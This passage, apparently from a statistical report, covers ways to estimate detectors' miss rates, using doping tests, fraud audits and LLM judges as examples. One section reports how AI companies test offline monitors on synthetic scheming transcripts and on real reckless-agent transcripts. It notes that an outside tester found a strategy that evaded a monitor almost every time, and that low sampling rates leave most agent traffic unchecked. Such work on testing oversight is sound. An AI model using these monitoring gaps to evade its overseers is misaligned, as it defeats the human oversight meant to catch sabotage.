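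A capture-recapture study could treat urine tests and the biological passport as two detectors and count the athletes whom each confirmed. At the 2011 World Championships, only two athletes tested positive, so the overlap could have been at most two. The detectors would also be dependent. Sottas and colleagues recommend using abnormal blood profiles to choose whom to test further, which makes athletes caught by one method more likely to be caught by the other. Athletes who take low doses may escape both, since the drug clears quickly and changes the blood less. Both kinds of dependence would make the estimated miss rate too low. Re-tests of stored samples can find cases that the original analysis missed, and they don't require the assumption of independence.

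## Planted cases: measuring misses on examples made for the purpose

An analyst can estimate a detector's miss rate by creating true cases on purpose and counting how many it misses. This requires neither a second detector nor an estimate of prevalence. For example, a bank could stage 100 frauds against its own accounts, send them through its systems among the day's real payments, and count how many nobody flags. If 20 get through, the estimated miss rate is 20%.

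Staff should not know which cases are planted, because people look harder when they know someone is testing them. The planted cases should also go through the whole procedure. If the bank feeds the staged frauds straight to its software, it learns how often the software raises an alert, but not whether an investigator would have read the alert and recognised the fraud.

### How many cases to plant

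With n planted cases and k misses, the estimated miss rate is m = k/n, and its standard error is √(m(1 − m)/n). For 20 misses in 100, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and the exact 95% binomial interval runs from 13% to 29%. If there are no misses, the upper limits given earlier for short comparison lists apply, so with 59 planted cases and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is just under 5%.

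These formulas do not include prevalence. However rare fraud is, staff can make as many cases as they need instead of searching random payments for real ones.

The interval assumes that each planted case is an independent test. Twenty slightly different copies of each of five frauds are not 100 independent tests, because software that misses one copy will probably miss the others. The formula for repeated judgments by one language model applies here too. If the correlation between copies is 0.5, the 100 cases carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

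### An unknown mix of real cases

A larger planted set gives a more precise miss rate for cases like the planted ones. To apply that rate to real cases, the analyst has to assume that the two are alike. If real cases come in several kinds, the overall miss rate is a weighted sum:

M = w1 × m1 + w2 × m2 + …

Here m1 is the miss rate for the first kind and w1 is the share of real true cases that belong to it. Planting measures the m's but gives no information about the w's.

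Suppose the bank's procedure misses 5% of obvious frauds and 80% of subtle ones. If a share w of real frauds are subtle, the overall miss rate is 5% + 75% × w.

| Share of real frauds that are subtle | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
| 75% | 61% |
| 100% | 80% |

A test with equal numbers of each kind would give an overall rate of 42.5%, but only because the testers chose equal numbers. Planting 10,000 of each kind would measure the 5% and 80% rates almost exactly, but the overall rate for real cases could still be anywhere between them.

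The real frauds that the bank has confirmed give some information about the mix, but they overrepresent the obvious kind. If half of all frauds are subtle, only 17% of the caught ones will be. The analyst can correct for this by dividing the number caught of each kind by its sensitivity. With nine obvious frauds and one subtle one confirmed, the estimated totals are 9.5 and 5, which implies an overall miss rate of 31%. If all ten had been obvious, the estimated miss rate would be 5%, and with eight obvious and two subtle it would be 46%. A dozen confirmed cases are too few for this correction, as they were for capture-recapture.

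The correction also can't account for kinds of fraud that the procedure always misses or that nobody thought to plant. If the average miss rate is 20% for the planted kinds, and 30% of real frauds are of an unplanted kind, the overall miss rate could be from 14% to 44%.

### Volunteers who take EPO

Anti-doping researchers create true cases by giving volunteers a known drug. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which 48 trained cyclists received weekly injections for eight weeks. Half received EPO, at an average of 5,000 international units (IU) a week in the first month and 7,000 in the second, and half a placebo. Staff at an accredited laboratory in Ghent knew that the urine samples came from a study, but not who had taken EPO.

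The laboratory's main urine test flagged 63.8% of the samples from the EPO group, a miss rate of 36%. Its sensitivity depended heavily on the time since the last injection.

| Days since last injection | Share of samples flagged |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 81% |
| 3 to 6 | 95% to 100% |
| 7 | about 50% |
| 11 | 29% |
| 12 | 18% |
| 13 and 16 | 0% |

The 36% is therefore an average of the daily miss rates, weighted by when the study scheduled its samples. Two of the seven samples planned for each cyclist fell about 12 days after the last injection. The miss rate would have been at most 5% if every sample had come from days 3 to 6, and 100% if all had come from day 13 or 16.

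It also leaves out 17 samples in which the test found no EPO, not even the kind the body makes. Fourteen of these came from the EPO group, and counting them as misses raises the miss rate to about 42%.

Heuberger and colleagues also tested the biological passport. They had no access to the official software, so they approximated it and sent the resulting blood profiles to two professional evaluators. Each evaluator marked 21 of 23 EPO users as suspicious or positive, a miss rate of 9%, with an exact 95% interval from 1% to 28%.

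*Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO* (Ashenden, Gough and colleagues, 2011) reports the opposite result for smaller, more frequent doses. Ten people received EPO injections twice a week for up to 12 weeks. The total mass of haemoglobin in their blood rose by 10%, about as much as from transfusing two bags of blood, but the passport software flagged none of them while they were taking the drug. With ten misses out of ten, the miss rate for this regimen is at least 74%, with 95% confidence.

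*Altitude and Erythropoietin*, a 2022 review, gives the doses as 20 to 30 IU per kilogram. For someone weighing 80 kilograms, that is 3,200 to 4,800 IU a week, not far below the cyclists' 5,000. Dividing the total into small doses may matter more than its size. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* (Krumm and Faiss, 2021) lists no significant change in haemoglobin concentration or in the share of new red cells among Ashenden's volunteers. In another study it lists, runners given 50 IU per kilogram every two days had a 10% rise in haemoglobin concentration after four weeks.

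The two passport studies also used different rules for what counts as a flag. Heuberger and colleagues counted any profile that an evaluator found suspicious, while Ashenden and colleagues counted only what the software marked as abnormal. A human expert might have noticed something in the profiles Ashenden and colleagues collected. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* also points out that Ashenden and colleagues took no samples after the injections ended. The body makes fewer new red cells then, so the passport might have caught some of the ten later.

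Neither study shows how often real dopers choose small doses, or how long after an injection they give a sample. Heuberger and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2017, laboratories tested 200,451 urine samples for EPO and similar drugs and found 305 positives, or 0.15%. Dividing by the study's sensitivity of 63.8% would suggest that only 0.24% of the samples came from users. Yet the blood studies at two world championships estimated that 15% to 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping. Different populations and the use of transfusions explain some of this gap, but athletes who know how long a dose stays detectable can also time their injections to avoid testing positive. This is also why dosing studies can give much lower miss rates than the athlete surveys imply.

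### Test samples for laboratories

WADA also plants samples in its accredited laboratories, which must perform satisfactorily on them to keep their accreditation. Meija and Barroso (2023), in *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework*, describe two main types. Fifteen a year are "blind", meaning the laboratory knows they are test samples but not what they contain. Another five are "double-blind". Anti-doping organisations deliver these with ordinary samples, and the laboratory can't tell them from an athlete's.

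Double-blind samples are better evidence about routine work, but a laboratory that found the drug in all five of its samples could still have a miss rate of up to 45%. According to a WADA statement published by AIMS, an alliance of sports federations, each laboratory can expect at least 20 test samples a year. If all 20 contained a drug and the laboratory found every one, the upper limit would be 14%. Pooling the five double-blind samples from each of 30 laboratories would reduce the limit to 2%, but this would apply to the average across laboratories, and one laboratory's miss rate could be much higher.

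Lenient marking can also hide poor performance. In one 2023 round, laboratories reported 1,350 measured quantities, and none was three or more standard deviations from the expected value. Meija and Barroso took this to suggest that the marking was too conservative. For one steroid, their new statistical model found significant bias in four laboratories, only two of which the conventional analysis had flagged.

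The samples measure the miss rate of a laboratory, not of the whole testing system. They also can't include a drug that the organisers don't know about. Supply can be a problem even for known drugs. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* notes that laboratories cannot always get the reference materials they need to identify some newer drugs.

### Synthetic transcripts for AI monitors

AI companies run monitor models on the transcripts of the agents they use for their own research and programming. This monitoring is offline, meaning the monitor checks a transcript after the agent has acted. Confirmed cases are scarce, so companies test their monitors on synthetic transcripts that contain the kind of harmful action they fear.

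Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes two monitors, one of which covers only the agent's output, including its written reasoning. This monitor flagged 96% of conversations selected for stealthiness from a sabotage benchmark, but only 72% of single passages of reasoning that Anthropic generated by telling a model to act as if it were misaligned. In some of the missed passages, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

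The other monitor also covers the prompts. Anthropic tested an early version and a later one that reasons in writing before giving a verdict.

| Test cases | Early version flagged | Later version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Transcripts that people made in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
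| Medium-effort attack strategies from outside tester | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Outside tester's best strategy | about 0% | about 0% |

The outside tester worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. The figures for medium-effort attacks are counts of strategies, not transcripts.

The later version caught every synthetic transcript but missed two of the seven real ones, one more than the early version. Seven cases are too few to show that it had got worse, and the 95% interval for its miss rate on real cases runs from 4% to 71%. But there is no sign that the improvement on synthetic transcripts carried over to real ones. The real cases are a useful check because staff had often found them without the monitor, although behaviour that people notice unaided may be easier to catch than behaviour they miss.

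METR's tester found a strategy at the other extreme. If the monitor misses all misbehaviour that uses the tester's best strategy and catches all ordinary misbehaviour, its overall miss rate equals the share of real misbehaviour that uses that strategy. Anthropic concedes that a model that knew of certain strategies could evade the monitor almost every time. Its case for the monitor therefore depends on what its models know and would attempt, which the flag rates do not measure.

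OpenAI has published less detail. IT Brief Australia reports that the company said its latest monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. OpenAI added that the test is easier for the monitor than real deployment in several respects.

Cases already known from other sources can partly replace planted ones. In an account of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four incidents the company already knew about. Using real incidents avoids the question of whether planted cases resemble real ones, but finding all four is consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%. Known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones.

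### From a flag to a human reviewer

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) that outsiders can't judge either company's monitoring from what it has published. Its main objection to Anthropic's figures is that they count flags, and a flagged transcript may never reach a person. Anthropic's system filters out common false alarms, summarises what is left, and passes the most worrying cases to people, who review about 50 a week. A synthetic transcript flagged in a separate test doesn't have to compete with real traffic for one of those places.

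For the whole system, sensitivity is a product:

share of misbehaviour monitored × share flagged × share passed to a reviewer × share the reviewer escalates.

Suppose these shares are 80%, 90%, 50% and 80%. Multiplied together, they mean the system catches about 29% of misbehaviour and misses 71%, even though the monitor's own miss rate is only 10%.

The share of traffic monitored may be the smallest factor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a later Anthropic report, lists sampling rates from 100% for one type of agent traffic down to 0.02% for traffic outside the main categories. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its assessment of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Even a perfect monitor would miss 99.8% of misbehaving transcripts if it covered only one in 500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment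 and security efforts* (2026) announced that offline monitoring now covers most other forms of internal agent use.

GovAI recommends that companies report the share of output they monitor for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to a reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. Multiplying the three shares would give an estimate of the fraction of all attacks that are escalated. GovAI also recommends reporting the delay between an attack and its detection, because a correct flag may come too late to prevent harm.

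Its last recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble those a misaligned model might make, because otherwise outsiders can learn little from the reported shares. This recommendation is the hardest to follow, because nobody has a collection of real attacks by capable, misaligned models to compare the synthetic ones with. GovAI similarly objects that OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' reports shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

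### Error rates that do not carry over between agents

Even a realistic test may go out of date when the agent changes. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, study this problem for language models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task. Here a true case is a success, and the judge's sensitivity is the share of successes that it recognises. Evaluators often measure a judge's error rates once, on a sample that people have labelled, and then use them to correct every agent's score:

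corrected success rate = (share the judge accepts − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

The correction fails if the judge's errors depend on the kind of transcript and agents produce different kinds. Ameur and colleagues quote an earlier analysis of three judges of web-browsing agents but did not rerun it. The judges' sensitivities were 84%, 88% and 88% for the shortest third of transcripts, and 18%, 36% and 48% for the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since longer transcripts could come from harder tasks.

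The first judge's figures show how large the error can be. Suppose that 80% of the successes in the labelled sample are short and 20% are long, so the judge's average sensitivity is 71%. A new agent succeeds half the time, but 80% of its successes are long, so the judge's sensitivity for it is 31%. If the false-positive rate is 5% throughout, the judge accepts 18% of the new agent's attempts. Correcting that figure with the sample's 71% sensitivity gives an estimated success rate of 20%, when the true rate is 50%.

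Ameur and colleagues derive a general formula for the error. With a constant false-positive rate, it is

error = true success rate × (sensitivity for this agent − sensitivity in the sample) / (sensitivity in the sample − false-positive rate).

The error doesn't shrink as the labelled sample grows. In simulations with four agents, a correction based on the judge's exact average error rates was wrong by as much as 24.5 percentage points. Its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Taking the majority of several answers from the judge does not reliably help, because if the judge is usually wrong about some kind of transcript, the majority answer is wrong even more often.

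One response is to measure the error rates separately for each kind of transcript, but this requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided transcripts into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of a new agent's transcripts belonged to kinds with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, the share was 80%, but the estimated success rate was still off by 7.7 points on average.

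They recommend auditing each agent's own transcripts instead. A statistical model predicts the outcome of every transcript, and people then label a random sample chosen with known probabilities. For each labelled transcript, the analyst subtracts the prediction from the label, divides the difference by the probability of selection, and adds the result to the prediction. The average over all transcripts is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In the simulation with 48 kinds, labelling a random 12% of transcripts reduced the average error to about 2 points.

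If an audit is impossible, they propose reporting a range. In one of their examples, 20% of an agent's transcripts are of kinds that the labelled sample doesn't cover. Treating all of these as failures gives a success rate of 44.5%, and treating them all as successes gives 64.5%. The true rate, 52.5%, is within this range. Extrapolating from short transcripts gives 43.1%, which is below it.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor's miss rate, which could change when a new agent works for longer or hides its actions differently. When Anthropic put harmless text in front of its test transcripts, the early version of its second monitor flagged 81% of them after 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) and 77% after 400,000, while the later version flagged 87% at both lengths. A company would therefore need to plant new cases in the new agent's transcripts. Random audits help less here than in Ameur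 and colleagues' simulations, where successes were common, because a random sample may contain no misbehaviour.

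## Limits that need no independence: re-tests, random audits and outside constraints

Planted cases can give a precise miss rate, but only for cases like the ones planted. Confessions, better tests and second looks at old records also reveal real misses. Each one is direct evidence about the detector, and a few can put a limit on its miss rate even if every detector involved makes the same mistakes.

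### A lower limit from misses found later

Suppose a detector catches 20 true cases, and investigators later confirm 30 more among the items it passed. There are then at least 50 true cases, of which the detector missed at least 30, so its miss rate is at least 60%. With c cases caught and k misses found later,

miss rate ≥ k / (c + k).

The true miss rate is M / (c + M), where M counts every missed case, found or not. This fraction rises with M, and M is at least k, so the limit holds however investigators found the 30 cases. Later discoveries can only raise it. Chao's lower limit extrapolates to cases that nobody has found, which requires assumptions about the detectors.

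The counts must be right. Each later find must be a true case among the items the detector screened. If 10 of the 30 finds were false alarms, the limit would fall from the stated 60% to 50% (20 in 40). The correct limit would also be 50% (30 in 60) if the count had left out 10 cases that the detector caught.

### Re-tests of Olympic samples

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored athletes' samples since the 2004 Games in Athens so that laboratories can re-test them when methods improve. According to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*, the IOC extended the storage period from eight years to ten after the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro.

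The IOC (2017) reports about 4,800 tests during the Beijing 2008 Games and 1,053 samples selected for re-testing. London 2012 had about 5,000 tests, and the International Testing Agency (ITA), which took over the re-testing programme in 2018, reports a final total of 2,727 re-tested samples in its *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022). The next table shows how the lower limit rose as re-tests continued. The numbers caught during each Games come from the IOC's *Fight Against Doping* (2019), and the percentages are calculated from the published counts.

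| Games | Re-tests counted up to | Caught during the Games | Found by re-tests | Miss rate at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 2009 | 7 | 5 | 42% |
| Beijing 2008 | November 2017 | 7 | 65 | 90% |
| London 2012 | 2015 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| London 2012 | November 2017 | 9 | 49 | 84% |
| London 2012 | End of programme | 9 | 73 | 89% |
| Rio 2016 | July 2019 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Rio 2016 | March 2026 | 8 | 11 | 58% |

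A low limit may only mean that little re-testing has been done so far. In 2015, the London results were consistent with a miss rate of 10%, but by November 2017 further re-tests had shown that the rate was above 80%. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that testing was better in Rio than in Beijing.

Most of the London cases involved anabolic steroids that laboratories found with a "long-term metabolite" test, which detects breakdown products that stay in the body for longer. That test did not exist during the Games. The 89% therefore reflects what laboratories could find in 2012, not how carefully they worked, and we can infer little from it about laboratories that have used the newer test from the start.

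The Rio figure is less certain than the others. AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests from 2016* (2026) reported ten cases in January 2026, when the programme was nearly complete, and the ITA (2026) announced another positive re-test in March. A positive re-test is not yet a proven violation, though the ITA has since reported a ruling against one athlete, a Belarusian wrestler. In the past, nearly all such findings have led to sanctions. The IOC (2017) counted 101 confirmed positives from the 2016 re-tests of Beijing and London samples and had issued about 100 sanctions from them by March 2017.

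A bigger uncertainty is how many athletes the original tests in Rio caught. The IOC's figure of eight covers only cases it handled itself. Castro, Nogueira and colleagues, who worked at the Rio laboratory, report a prohibited substance in 29 of the 4,913 samples analysed during the Olympics. Some of the 29 may have come from athletes with medical permission or belonged to cases that other organisations handled. If all 29 count as caught, the lower limit falls from 58% to 11 in 40, or 28%.

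The same gap could affect the other two Games, but it would weaken the limits there less. If other organisations had handled another 20 caught cases in Beijing, the limit would be 65 in 92, or 71%.

### What targeted selection does to the inference

The IOC and the ITA chose which samples to re-test based on the risk of doping in each sport and country, information from investigators and the condition of the sample, so the selection was not random. Stored urine is limited, so the IOC also preferred to wait for a new test before using any.

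A targeted search still gives a valid lower limit on the number of missed cases, because every missed case it finds counts in full, however investigators chose where to look. A well-aimed search also raises the limit faster than a random one.

The result becomes misleading when someone scales it up to the samples that nobody re-tested. The first wave of re-tests of London 2012 samples followed investigations into Russia's manipulation of its anti-doping system. The IOC's *The International Olympic Committee reanalyses further London 2012 samples for banned substances* gives 48 violations from just over 500 re-analyses (about 9%). The remaining 2,200 or so re-tests produced 25 more (about 1%).

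Applying the first wave's rate to all 5,000 tests would have predicted about 450 missed cases. The rate for the whole programme, 73 in 2,727, would give 134. Applying the later rate of 1% to the samples that nobody re-tested would add about 25 cases to the 73, for a total of roughly 100. The last figure is the most reasonable, but the later re-tests were targeted too, so the rate among the samples that nobody re-tested was probably below 1%.

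Targeting also distorts comparisons between groups. Russia had 21 of the 73 London violations, the most of any country, and weightlifting and athletics together had 64. These groups were expected to be at high risk, and the IOC had ordered that every London sample from a Russian athlete be examined. Countries with fewer re-tests had fewer chances for violations to be found.

The re-tests also don't give a useful upper limit. Laboratories did not re-test roughly 3,700 of the Beijing samples. If all of them had contained drugs, which nobody believes, the miss rate would have been over 99%. Re-testing a random sample of the stored bottles could have ruled that out.

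### An upper limit from random checks

An upper limit on the miss rate requires evidence about items that nobody had a reason to suspect. Suppose a detector catches 20 true cases and passes a million other items. Auditors pick 3,000 of the passed items at random, check each one thoroughly and find no misses. The formula given earlier for a run of cases without a miss then shows, with 95% confidence, that true cases make up at most about 0.1% of the passed items, or about 1,000 missed cases in the million.

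The detector caught only 20 cases and may have missed up to 1,000, so its miss rate could be as high as 1,000 in 1,020, or 98%.

For any large number n of clean checks, the limit on the share of true cases among the passed items is close to 3/n. With N passed items, the upper limit on the number of misses is 3N/n, and

upper limit on the miss rate = 3N / (3N + c × n).

Turning this round gives the number of clean checks needed for a chosen limit. For 20 caught cases and a million passed items:

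| Upper limit on miss rate | Most cases missed | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 980 | 3,100 |
| 90% | 180 | 17,000 |
| 75% | 60 | 50,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 150,000 |

The formula slightly overstates the work in the last row, because 150,000 items are a noticeable share of the million. Allowing for this reduces the number to check to about 139,000, which is still a lot of reading to show that a detector catches at least half of the true cases.

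The number of checks required depends on the ratio of passed items to caught cases. A detector that had caught 2,000 cases among the million would need only about 1,500 clean checks for the same 50% limit. Random audits therefore require far more checks when true cases are rare than when they are common.

A miss found in a random audit is far more informative than one found by a targeted search. If the 3,000 random checks turn up one miss, counting that miss alone puts the miss rate at 1 in 21 (5%) or higher. Because the checks are random, we can also infer with 95% confidence that there are at least 17 misses in the million, which raises the lower limit to 17 in 37 (46%). The best single estimate is 333 misses, a miss rate of 94%.

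### The Begg-Greenes correction

When auditors have found enough misses to estimate a rate, the Begg-Greenes correction turns it into a sensitivity. Let F be the number of flagged items and p the share of checked flags that are true cases. Let U be the number of passed items and r the share of checked passed items that are true cases. Then

sensitivity = F × p / (F × p + U × r).

This is the calculation that gave 80% in Alonzo's screening example.

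The chance of a check can differ between groups of passed items, as long as the analyst has recorded the groups and every passed item within a group had the same chance. The analyst then replaces U × r with a sum over the groups, U1 × r1 + U2 × r2 and so on.

Suppose a bank's software catches 600 frauds and passes a million payments, of which 100,000 come from new customers and 900,000 from established ones. Auditors expect more fraud among new customers, so they check 2,000 of those payments and 1,000 of the others. They find 10 misses in the first group and one in the second. The estimated number of missed frauds is

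100,000 × 10/2,000 + 900,000 × 1/1,000 = 500 + 900 = 1,400,

so the miss rate is 1,400 in 2,000, or 70%. An analyst who ignored the groups and applied 11 misses in 3,000 to all million payments would get about 3,700 missed frauds and a miss rate of 86%.

One payment accounts for 900 of the 1,400. The estimated miss rate would be 45% without it and 79% with a second one like it. Correct weights remove the bias from uneven checking, but the estimate still depends heavily on a few finds in the groups that auditors checked least.

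### Sampling by the detector's score

Many detectors score each item and flag those above a threshold. If the scores are any good, an item just below the threshold is more likely to be a true case than one near the bottom. Auditors can therefore check many of the unflagged items with high scores and few of those with low scores, then weight the true cases they find as in the bank example.

Whether this helps depends on where the misses are. Suppose a detector has caught 20 cases and missed 100, a miss rate of 83%. Auditors can check 3,000 of the million items it passed. They choose 2,000 from the 10,000 with the highest scores and 1,000 from the other 990,000.

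| | Misses mostly just below the threshold | Misses mostly among low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among the top 10,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Misses among the other 990,000 | 10 | 90 |
| Expected finds in 3,000 random checks | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected finds in the score-based audit | 18 | 2 |
| Typical estimate of the miss rate | 82% | 33% |

In the first situation, the score-based audit finds about 18 misses and gives an estimate close to the truth. A purely random audit would find no misses about three times in four.

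In the second situation, auditors typically find two misses among the high scores, scale them up to 10 and conclude that the detector misses a third of true cases. They have about a 9% chance of finding a miss among the low scores. If they do, that one item represents 990 others and the estimated miss rate jumps to 98%. The estimated number of misses is right on average over many audits, but a company that runs only one will probably get a figure that is much too low.

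The auditors can't tell from their results which situation they are in. Finding fewer misses at each lower score suggests only that misses of the kind the detector partly recognises will soon run out. A fraud designed to look like an ordinary payment may get the same score as an ordinary payment.

Score-based sampling also doesn't improve the guaranteed upper limit. If auditors check only 1,000 low-scoring items and find no misses, there could still be nearly 3,000 misses among the low scores, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 98% to 99%. Auditors who want both a good estimate and a guaranteed limit also need a sizeable random sample.

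### Checkers who miss cases themselves

All these calculations assume that a thorough check reveals the truth, but human reviewers overlook things, and a second laboratory test may be unable to detect some drugs. Let h be the share of missed cases that checkers would recognise on examination. If the checkers find true cases in a share r of the items they examine, and never raise false alarms, the real share is r/h.

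With h = 50%, the clean audit of 3,000 items is consistent with up to 2,000 misses in the million instead of 1,000, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises to 99%. Lowering that limit to 50% would take 300,000 checks. If h is unknown and might be close to zero, a clean audit gives no upper limit.

If reviewers overlook the same share of true cases among flagged and passed items, both totals are too low by the same factor and the estimated miss rate is still correct. But reviewers looking at a flagged item know that something may be wrong, and often where to look, so they may recognise a larger share of the true cases there. Suppose they confirm 100 true cases among the flagged items, and their audit implies another 100 among the passed items, for an apparent miss rate of 50%. If they recognise 90% of true cases among flagged items but only 50% among passed items, the real totals are about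 111 and 200, and the miss rate is about 64%.

Planting known cases among the audited items is one way to measure h, although the planted cases then have to resemble the real ones.

The lower limit from later discoveries remains valid when checkers miss cases, because overlooking a case can only lower the limit. False alarms by checkers, however, can greatly inflate the estimated number of misses. If reviewers wrongly call one innocent item in 1,000 a true case, they will report about three misses in 3,000 checks of a set that contains none. Scaled to the full million items, that gives 1,000 imaginary misses and a miss rate of 98% for a detector that may have missed nothing. When true cases are rare, a second reviewer should confirm every miss that an audit finds.

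The Olympic re-tests had the first of these problems. In 2017 the IOC thought new tests for EPO, blood transfusions and growth hormone might arrive within three years, and wanted to save urine for them. A London sample that passed the steroid re-test could still have come from an athlete who had doped in any of these ways.

### What agreement between models can establish

Instead of paying people to check a random sample, an analyst might ask several language models to label every item and look at how often they agree. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that such labels establish nothing about prevalence if the models' errors may depend on each other in any way and no further restrictions are imposed.

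The proof takes one line. Let P(y) be the observed share of items with a pattern of labels y, such as "models 1 and 2 flag it, model 3 does not". Let f1(y) be the share of true cases with that pattern, f0(y) the share of other items with it, and q the prevalence. Then

P(y) = q × f1(y) + (1 − q) × f0(y).

Suppose the labels are unrelated to the truth, so f1 and f0 both equal P. The right-hand side becomes q × P(y) + (1 − q) × P(y), which equals P(y) for every q from 0 to 1.

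For example, three models might all flag the same tenth of a set of comments as toxic. If all three are only detecting swear words, and swearing is unrelated to toxicity as the analyst defines it, their agreement is compatible with any prevalence, not just a tenth. Latent class models rule out this possibility by assuming that the three models' errors are independent, since models with independent errors could not agree so closely by chance.

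Some weaker assumptions don't help. For example, an analyst could assume that true cases receive at least as many flags as other items, but labels unrelated to the truth also satisfy this condition, because the two groups then receive equally many. A larger sample doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues show that any method whose 95% confidence intervals are valid without further assumptions must return the whole range from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples.

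### A minimum sensitivity from outside

Outside evidence about accuracy does narrow the range. Let w be the share of items that a model flags. Suppose the analyst knows from other data that the model flags at least a share a of true cases, and passes at least a share b of the rest. True cases alone produce flags on at least q × a of all items, so w ≥ q × a, and

q ≤ w / a.

In the other direction, flags can come from at most all of the true cases and a share 1 − b of the rest. So w ≤ q + (1 − q)(1 − b), which rearranges to

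q ≥ (w + b − 1) / b.

For a single yes-or-no label, Chen and colleagues prove that these limits are sharp, meaning that every prevalence between them is compatible with the data and the assumptions, so narrowing the range requires an additional assumption or measurement.

One example uses 1,000 items that experts had labelled toxic or not. The true prevalence was 65%. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the items, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%, which gives limits of 49.7% and 70.7% on the prevalence. Two weaker models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, gave wider ranges that contained this one, so adding them did not narrow it.

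| Information used | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from each of the three models | 49.7% | 70.7% |
| Same, with cautious minimum accuracies | 46.8% | 74.4% |
| Only the number of models that flagged each item | 34.8% | 73.1% |

The second row replaces each measured accuracy with the lower end of its confidence interval. Chen and colleagues recommend this, ideally with accuracy measured on separate data. The third row shows the effect of losing the record of which model gave which label. For a further 28,194 items, only the vote counts were kept, and the range was 55.4% to 100%.

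Comparing the ranges can also reveal a wrong assumption. If one model's lower limit is above another's upper limit, no prevalence fits both ranges, so at least one of the assumed accuracies must be wrong for these items. If the ranges overlap, the accuracies could still be wrong.

The same theory covers random audits as a special case. Chen and colleagues show that if at least a share λ of the unflagged items are not true cases, prevalence is at most 1 − λ × (share unflagged). With λ = 99.9% from the audit of 3,000 items, the formula gives the same limit of about 1,000 missed cases.

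### From prevalence to a miss rate

When true cases are rare, the lower limit on prevalence is usually zero. If a model flags 0.5% of items and its specificity is known only to be at least 99%, all of its flags could be false alarms. Confirming the flags solves this problem because it removes the false alarms, so b becomes 1.

Return to the 20 caught and 30 missed cases. All detectors together, including whatever turned up the missed ones, have found D = 50 true cases. Suppose that together they catch at least a share a of all true cases. By the same reasoning as above, the true total N satisfies

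D ≤ N ≤ D / a.

The first detector's sensitivity is 20/N. It is therefore at most 20/50 and at least a × 20/50, and

60% ≤ miss rate ≤ 1 − 0.4 × a.

If the detectors together catch at least half of true cases, there are at most 100 true cases. In that case, the first detector missed at most 80 of them, and its miss rate is between 60% and 80%.

| Share of true cases that all detectors together catch, at least | Range for the first detector's miss rate |
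|---|---|
| 90% | 60% to 64% |
| 75% | 60% to 70% |
| 50% | 60% to 80% |
| 25% | 60% to 90% |
| 10% | 60% to 96% |

The calculation allows any dependence between the detectors. They may all miss the same cases, as long as those cases make up no more than the allowed share. Instead of defending an assumption of independence, the analyst has to defend the minimum a.

Evidence for a can come from planted cases, a random audit or an independent estimate of prevalence. A survey showing that there could be no more than 100 true cases among the items would establish a = 50% directly. Knowing that one detector catches at least half of true cases is also enough, because the group catches at least as many as any single detector in it. The analyst cannot estimate a from the detectors' overlap, because that would again require assuming that the detectors are independent.

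Assuming a minimum for the share of cases found adds little when the lower limit on the miss rate is already high. For Beijing, the IOC counted 72 cases from tests and re-tests, seven of them found during the Games. If these were at least half of all the doping athletes who gave samples, the original miss rate was between 90% and 95%. If they were at least a tenth, it could have been as high as 99%. Either way, the original tests missed at least 90% of the doping athletes. A minimum is worth more effort when the lower limit is low, because the first detector could then be either fairly good or very poor.

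### Judges whose error rates lie within a range

Limits are awkward to set when an analyst has several weak pieces of information, such as a few human labels, many labels from a language model acting as a judge, and a rough idea of the judge's accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines all three into a single estimate of how often another model's answers are failures. Here the failures are the true cases and the judge is the detector.

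Let q be the failure rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. An answer with both a human and a judge label falls into one of four groups:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Human finds failure | q × s | q × (1 − s) |
| Human finds none | (1 − q) × f | (1 − q) × (1 − f) |

An answer with only a judge label is flagged with probability q × s + (1 − q) × f. The method looks for the values of q, s and f that make all the observed counts most likely, keeping s and f within set ranges.

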